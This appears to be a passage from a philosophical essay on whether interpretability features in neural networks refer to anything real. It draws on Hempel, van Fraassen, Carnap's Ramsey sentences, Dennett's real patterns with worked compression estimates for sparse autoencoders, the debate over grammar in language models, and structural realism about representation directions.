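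Shared data are harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement. Most large language models learn from much the same websites, and if those sites repeat a myth, the models may all agree on it. Perrin's methods had no such common source. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models of other kinds of data move towards language models more than language models move towards them, and suggests that they may all be converging on the structure that language imposes on experience. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that without an account of what makes a representation stand for one thing and not another, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for representation.

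The image classifiers are a partial answer. People chose the categories, but the classifiers received only pictures and category numbers, not the category names. If the directions for "dog" and "wolf" are close together in both a classifier and a language model, the classifier learned the similarity from photographs and the language model learned it from sentences. The simplest explanation is that dogs resemble wolves and that people write about them in similar ways.

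Agreement between models is therefore mainly evidence about whether a latent variable refers to something in the world, and it is strongest for broad categories that models learn from different kinds of data. It is weak evidence about whether the variable refers to something in the network, because models can share information without using it. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, but removing the information it used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. This result is uncertain because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63 per cent of the time, so the probe may have found very little information to remove.

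## Instrumentalism, Carnap's neutrality and real patterns

Evidence from intervention, success and agreement matters only to someone who thinks that a term either refers or doesn't. Some philosophers think that whether a term refers is the wrong question, or that saying it does commits us to much less than realists suppose.

### Theories as devices for inference

Hempel offered an instrumentalist reading of theories to nominalists, who accept individual objects but not properties or sets. On this reading, a theory is a complicated device for inferring some observation statements from others, and words such as "electron" are "meaningless auxiliary marks" used in the inference. Because the theory is not a statement, it can't be true or false.

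A researcher could treat a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent like this, using two rules:

1. If the latent's value is above 3, write down "the Arabic feature is on".
2. If you have written "the Arabic feature is on", predict that the model will reply in Arabic.

For an instrumentalist, a theoretical term is only a tool for getting from some observations to others. The rules for using it may be reliable or unreliable, but the term isn't used to assert anything, so there is no need to ask what it refers to. An eighteenth-century chemist who had treated "phlogiston" this way would have lost a tool when the theory was abandoned, but would not have had to give up a belief that phlogiston existed.

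Hempel pointed out that scientists don't use theories like this. They use theoretical sentences as premises and conclusions, alongside their data, and following rules instead would hinder them. He granted that the nominalist aims to clarify what scientists do rather than help them do it. But the theoretician's dilemma returns, because a single rule that goes straight from the latent's value to the prediction could replace the two above, and Craig's theorem guarantees that rules without the marks can make all the same deductive connections. An instrumentalist therefore still has to explain why scientists do better with the marks than without them.

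Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, takes a milder position about whole language models. He thinks they are good tools for studying language, but that it is an overstatement to call them models of human cognition. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. This is a fair reason not to assume that a model's latents match anything in a human mind. But the latents could still stand for something else, just as the aliens might well have brain states that stood for nouns and verbs.

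### Believing only what a theory implies about observables

Van Fraassen, a constructive empiricist, takes theories literally, so "There are electrons" means what it appears to mean and is either true or false. But someone who accepts a theory only has to believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable. A physicist can therefore use the theory of electrons every day and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

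The claim that a theory is empirically adequate already goes far beyond anyone's data, because it covers all observable events, past and future. A critic may ask why someone who takes that risk should refuse to believe in electrons too. Van Fraassen answers that believing in electrons adds risk without adding any test, since any observation that refuted this belief would also refute the claim of empirical adequacy.

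The same disagreement affects how to choose between theories. Votsis writes in *Machine Learning, Interpretability and the Scientific Realism Debate* that realists take simplicity and explanatory power as signs of truth, while anti-realists regard them as only practical advantages. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct a network's activations equally well, but one needs fewer latents at a time. A realist would take this as some evidence that the sparser SAE's latents are the network's own features, but a constructive empiricist would take it only as a reason to use that SAE.

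The meaning of "observable" is less clear for a network. Van Fraassen meant observable by the unaided human senses. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but a particle in a cloud chamber doesn't, because people can see only its trail. By this standard activations are unobservable, since they are electrical states of a memory chip and a researcher sees only numerals on a screen. A strict constructive empiricist would have to be as agnostic about activations as about features, although nobody in the debate doubts that activations exist.

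Hempel's boundary between the observable and the theoretical is more useful here, because he counted instrument readings as observational. If activations are observable, a constructive empiricist has little to be agnostic about. For example, the claim that later layers use the Arabic direction is a claim about how activations and outputs change when a researcher intervenes.

That leaves the interventions and inputs that nobody ever tries. Empirical adequacy concerns only what actually happens, so a theory of a network's features could be adequate even if it were wrong about what the network would have done in other circumstances. This is a real drawback, because a company that decides not to release a model because of what it would do is relying on a claim about such circumstances. If the claim is right, the decision prevents the events that would have confirmed it.

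There is more room for agnosticism about whether a latent refers to anything in the world. The disc that an Othello latent tracks is observable. But if a network had a latent for gravitational force, a constructive empiricist could trust the network's predictions of orbits and suspend judgement about whether the force existed.

### Features as instruments of discovery

The philosophers Yao and Hagar defend a narrower instrumentalism, about features that scientists find with machine learning. They distinguish parametric features, which belong to the trained network, from diagnostic features, which a method of analysis picks out, and from real-world features, which scientists hope to learn about by interpreting the other two.

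Suppose a network predicts heart disease from photographs of the retina. One method attributes the network's success to the width of the blood vessels, another to the colour of the optic disc, and scientists can interpret each result in several ways. A doctor who already knew how the disease affects the eye could choose between them. But scientists trying to discover something new often lack the knowledge to justify a choice. Yao and Hagar conclude that scientists should use features found this way only as instruments, not as evidence, and should be open about how they chose and what the alternatives were.

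This is good advice about method, but a realist can follow it too. Blood vessels have a width whatever the network does, and a study of other patients could show that the width predicts disease. Scientists can therefore acquire the missing knowledge once they have used the network to decide where to look.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap divided questions about existence into two kinds. Some are asked within a framework, a way of speaking that has rules for finding answers. "Is there a prime number between 20 and 25?" is asked within the framework of numbers, and a calculation gives the answer, 23. But those rules can't answer "Do numbers exist?" when the person asking is still deciding whether to talk about numbers at all. Carnap thought that question made sense only as a practical one about whether to adopt the framework.

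Interpretability researchers might agree that a model has a feature if SAEs trained with different seeds find the same direction, and removing that direction changes the model's output in the expected way. These tests could then answer "Does this layer have an Arabic feature?", but "Do networks really have features?" would become a choice between describing networks by directions, by single neurons or in some other way. This would explain why people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about whether features exist.

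However, the choice of framework isn't only practical. Talk of features could work well for one network and badly for another, and Carnap accepted that how well a framework works is a matter of fact. We can then ask why it works well where it does, and "because this network computes with directions" looks like a factual answer. Carnap could rightly reply that this answer already uses the framework, but a realist about features may only want the answer to be correct.

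### Something for both sides to accept

Carnap hoped that Ramsey sentences would separate the choice of language from the facts. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000) introduces and reproduces a 1959 lecture in which Carnap explained how. He had thought the Ramsey sentence was his own recent idea until he read the rest of Hempel's essay on the dilemma, looked up the reference, and found the passage underlined in his own copy of Ramsey's book.

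To show that a theory's Carnap sentence has no factual content and only helps to fix what the theory's terms mean, Carnap formed the Ramsey sentence of the Carnap sentence itself. For the theory of white phosphorus, this is "there are properties φ and ψ such that, if any two properties fit the theory, φ and ψ do". It is true by logic alone, because if some pair fits the theory, we can choose that pair, and if none does, any pair satisfies the conditional.

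An instrumentalist can accept the theory's Ramsey sentence because it contains no theoretical terms and has the same observational consequences as the theory. A realist can accept it because it asserts that there are things which behave as the theory describes. Both can accept the Carnap sentence as a rule for using words. Their only remaining dispute seems to be whether they prefer a language that includes the word "electron".

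Carnap saw a practical reason to prefer one. Without the word "temperature", a report of yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara would have to include the whole theory in which the term occurs. He therefore gave each theoretical term a definition, using a symbol from the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εₓF(x) stands for something that is F, if anything is, without settling which thing. Carnap's example was

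a = εₙ(n = 1 or n = 2 or n = 3)

Here *a* is one of the three numbers, but neither logic nor observation can determine whether it is 1. Carnap welcomed this, because physicists could make a term more specific later by adding postulates, but Lewis held that a term names nothing if several things fit it. On Carnap's definition, "the potato direction" could stand for one of the many directions that fit the activations equally well, and researchers could narrow the choice if they later found a reason to.

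In a separate essay, Psillos argued that Carnap's attempt at neutrality amounts to a form of structural realism and so faces Newman's objection. If φ and ψ can stand for any sets of things, the Ramsey sentence adds almost nothing to the theory's predictions, so an instrumentalist can accept it, but it doesn't express what a realist believes. If they can stand only for natural properties, it does express what a realist believes, but an instrumentalist has no reason to accept it. The claim that "something in the network plays the role of B₁" has the same problem. A sceptic can agree with it if any alignment map is allowed, but may well disagree if the map has to work on new cases.

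### When a pattern counts as real

Dennett proposed a less demanding kind of realism in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Dennett meant the idea to make room for beliefs and desires in a scientific picture of the world, and that philosophers have since extended it to other sciences. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even when the description includes the pattern's errors.

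Listing a string of 1,000 zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits. If the string alternates 0 and 1 except for 30 wrong symbols, it can be described by a rule and a list of errors. Stating the rule takes, say, 50 bits. Locating each error among 1,000 places takes about 10 bits, so correcting all 30 takes about 300. The total is about 350 bits, which is less than 1,000, so the pattern counts as real. With 120 errors, the total would be about 1,250 bits, and the pattern would not count as real.

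It would pass again with a better code, since a list of 120 places out of 1,000 can be compressed to about 525 bits. So whether we can show that a pattern is real depends partly on our skill at describing it.

Several incompatible patterns can also pass the test. Suppose that ten of the 30 errors fall on every hundredth symbol, which is 0 where the rule requires 1. A second rule could include this exception. If the exception takes 100 bits to state, the second rule takes 150 bits and leaves 20 errors, which take another 200, so the total is again 350. The two rules describe the data equally briefly but give different predictions for the 1,100th symbol. More data might show which rule is right, but it wouldn't help us choose between describing test scores by verbal and spatial ability and describing them by overall ability and the difference between verbal and spatial ability, because both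 descriptions fit every possible set of scores equally well.

### Testing features by compression

For features, the data are activations. Take a layer with 768 activations, each recorded to 8 bits, so listing one activation vector takes 6,144 bits. Suppose an SAE encodes the vector with 32 active latents out of 32,768. Identifying each active latent takes 15 bits and recording its value takes 8, so the code takes 736 bits.

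We also have to record the SAE's errors. If the SAE accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, its errors are about a third the size of the original activations, and each takes about 1.66 fewer bits to record with the same precision. That saves 1,276 bits, or 540 after subtracting the 736 bits needed for the code. If the SAE accounts for only 70 per cent, the saving is 667 bits, which is less than the code needs, so the features fail the test.

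Listing the directions takes about 200 million bits, so even the better SAE must encode about 370,000 vectors before it has saved that many bits. A language model computes one vector per token at each layer, so one layer produces that many vectors over a text about as long as three novels.

Passing this test would show that there is a real pattern in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A network with random weights can preserve patterns that were already in the text, and an SAE could compress its activations for that reason. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers should also record what the network does when they change its activations, and check whether the feature shortens the description of that record.

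### Grammar in language models

Linguists and philosophers have recently debated whether grammar is a real pattern in language models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that these models learn more than superficial regularities. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. GPT-2 preferred the right verb form in all but a few such tests.

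Some critics compare language models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' motions. An astronomer can reproduce any path with enough circles, so a good fit is no evidence of how the planets really move. Elliot Murphy and colleagues endorsed the comparison in a commentary, on the grounds that language models can approximate any function.

The comparison is a good reason not to infer much from fluent text alone. But Dennett's test requires a description to be shorter than the data as well as fit them, and a description with hundreds of epicycles may be longer than a list of the planet's positions. "The verb agrees with its subject" is very short and predicts a model's choices in a great many sentences. That the rule describes those choices so briefly is a fact about the trained model, even if the same network could have learned some other rule from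 other data.

Ryan Nefdt and Ladyman questioned how Futrell and Mahowald used Dennett's idea of real patterns. A standard example comes from the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off and produce complex moving shapes. Nefdt, in *Language, Science, and Structure*, holds that languages are real patterns, and UCT News' *Patterns of language* reports his view that they emerge from simple systems of rules in much the same way. Futrell and Mahowald reverse this order, with a tidy theory on top of a messy mechanism.

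*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the commentaries, answers that belief is a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, but attributing it to people still helps predict what they will say. Grammar could likewise be real in a language model even if no single circuit corresponds to it.

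This is a plausible account of grammar, but a weak defence of features. A researcher who talks about "the Arabic feature" means a component that one could find and remove. If the feature were like the belief about the moon, the phrase would correctly summarise the model's behaviour, but there would be no specific component to remove. Another commentator, Raphaël Millière, is more hopeful that researchers can work out which algorithms a model uses. Futrell and Mahowald expect the answers to come in "shades of gray", and they warn that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there.

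The test would be stricter if it required a pattern to hold in possible cases as well as actual ones. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good models of some aspects of language in so far as they capture its modal structure, which concerns what is possible or necessary as well as what has occurred. The stricter test would separate the two rules for the string, but not two descriptions that agree about every possible case.

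Nefdt also takes indispensability as a guide to which linguistic structure is real. Kleene's extra predicates are a reason for caution, because a theory may need them to have finitely many axioms even though they stand for nothing in its subject matter.

*Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* goes to the other extreme and accepts every pattern in data as evidence of some structure in the world. It criticises the criteria that Dennett, Ladyman and Don Ross have given for telling real patterns from bogus ones. Accepting every pattern seems right for mental tests, since people have an overall ability as well as a verbal and a spatial one. But if every pattern is real, calling a feature real gives no reason to prefer it to its rivals. A researcher still has to find out whether the pattern comes from the text, the network's weights or the SAE.

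### Knowing only the relations

Structural realists, who claim to know only how hidden things are related, could accept that different SAEs disagree about individual features. Their view suits neural networks in one respect. The direction for "dog" in one network has no reason to match the direction for "dog" in another, but the relations between directions may be the same:

| | First network | Second network |
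|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

No direction is the same in both networks, but in each the cosine between dog and wolf is 0.8, between wolf and teapot 0.6, and between dog and teapot 0. A structural realist can say that the networks match in these relations and that there is nothing further to match.

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) looked for this position among machine-learning researchers. The study classified five papers by whether they treat neurons and features as existing in their own right, whether they treat structure as discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether they treat it as a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object. It classified three as structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it, and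 none as structural realism.

This is very little evidence about the field. One person classified all the papers, and chose them partly because they were easy to follow without specialist knowledge. The classification also relies on wording, such as whether a paper describes structure as something researchers "uncover" or "build". Culcu counts Zachary Lipton as an idealist partly because he wrote that people want interpretations to serve goals they struggle to state formally. Someone who thinks networks discover real structure could agree with Lipton, because his claim is about why people want explanations.

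A bigger problem for structural realism about networks is deciding which relations count. The angles alone are not enough because, as Newman's objection implies, many other things stand in the same relations. We know that the first row of the table concerns dogs only because pictures of dogs or sentences about them produce those activations, and this is knowledge of more than structure.

The angles can also change while the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose an engineer doubles all the weights leading into the first neuron of the first network, along with its constant, and halves all the weights leading out. If the neuron uses the ReLU function, its activation doubles on every input and the halved weights cancel the change, so the network gives the same output as before for every input. But the direction for "dog" is now (2, 0) and the direction for "wolf" is (1.6, 0.6), so the cosine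 between them has risen from 0.8 to 0.94.

If the angle between "dog" and "wolf" were part of the network's knowledge about animals, the engineer would have changed that knowledge without changing anything the network could do. A structural realist can avoid this result by counting only relations that stay the same under such changes, such as how much a neuron's activation on a given input adds to the score of a given word. The similar angles in separately trained networks would then be partly a fact about dogs and wolves and partly about the scales that training gives the neurons.
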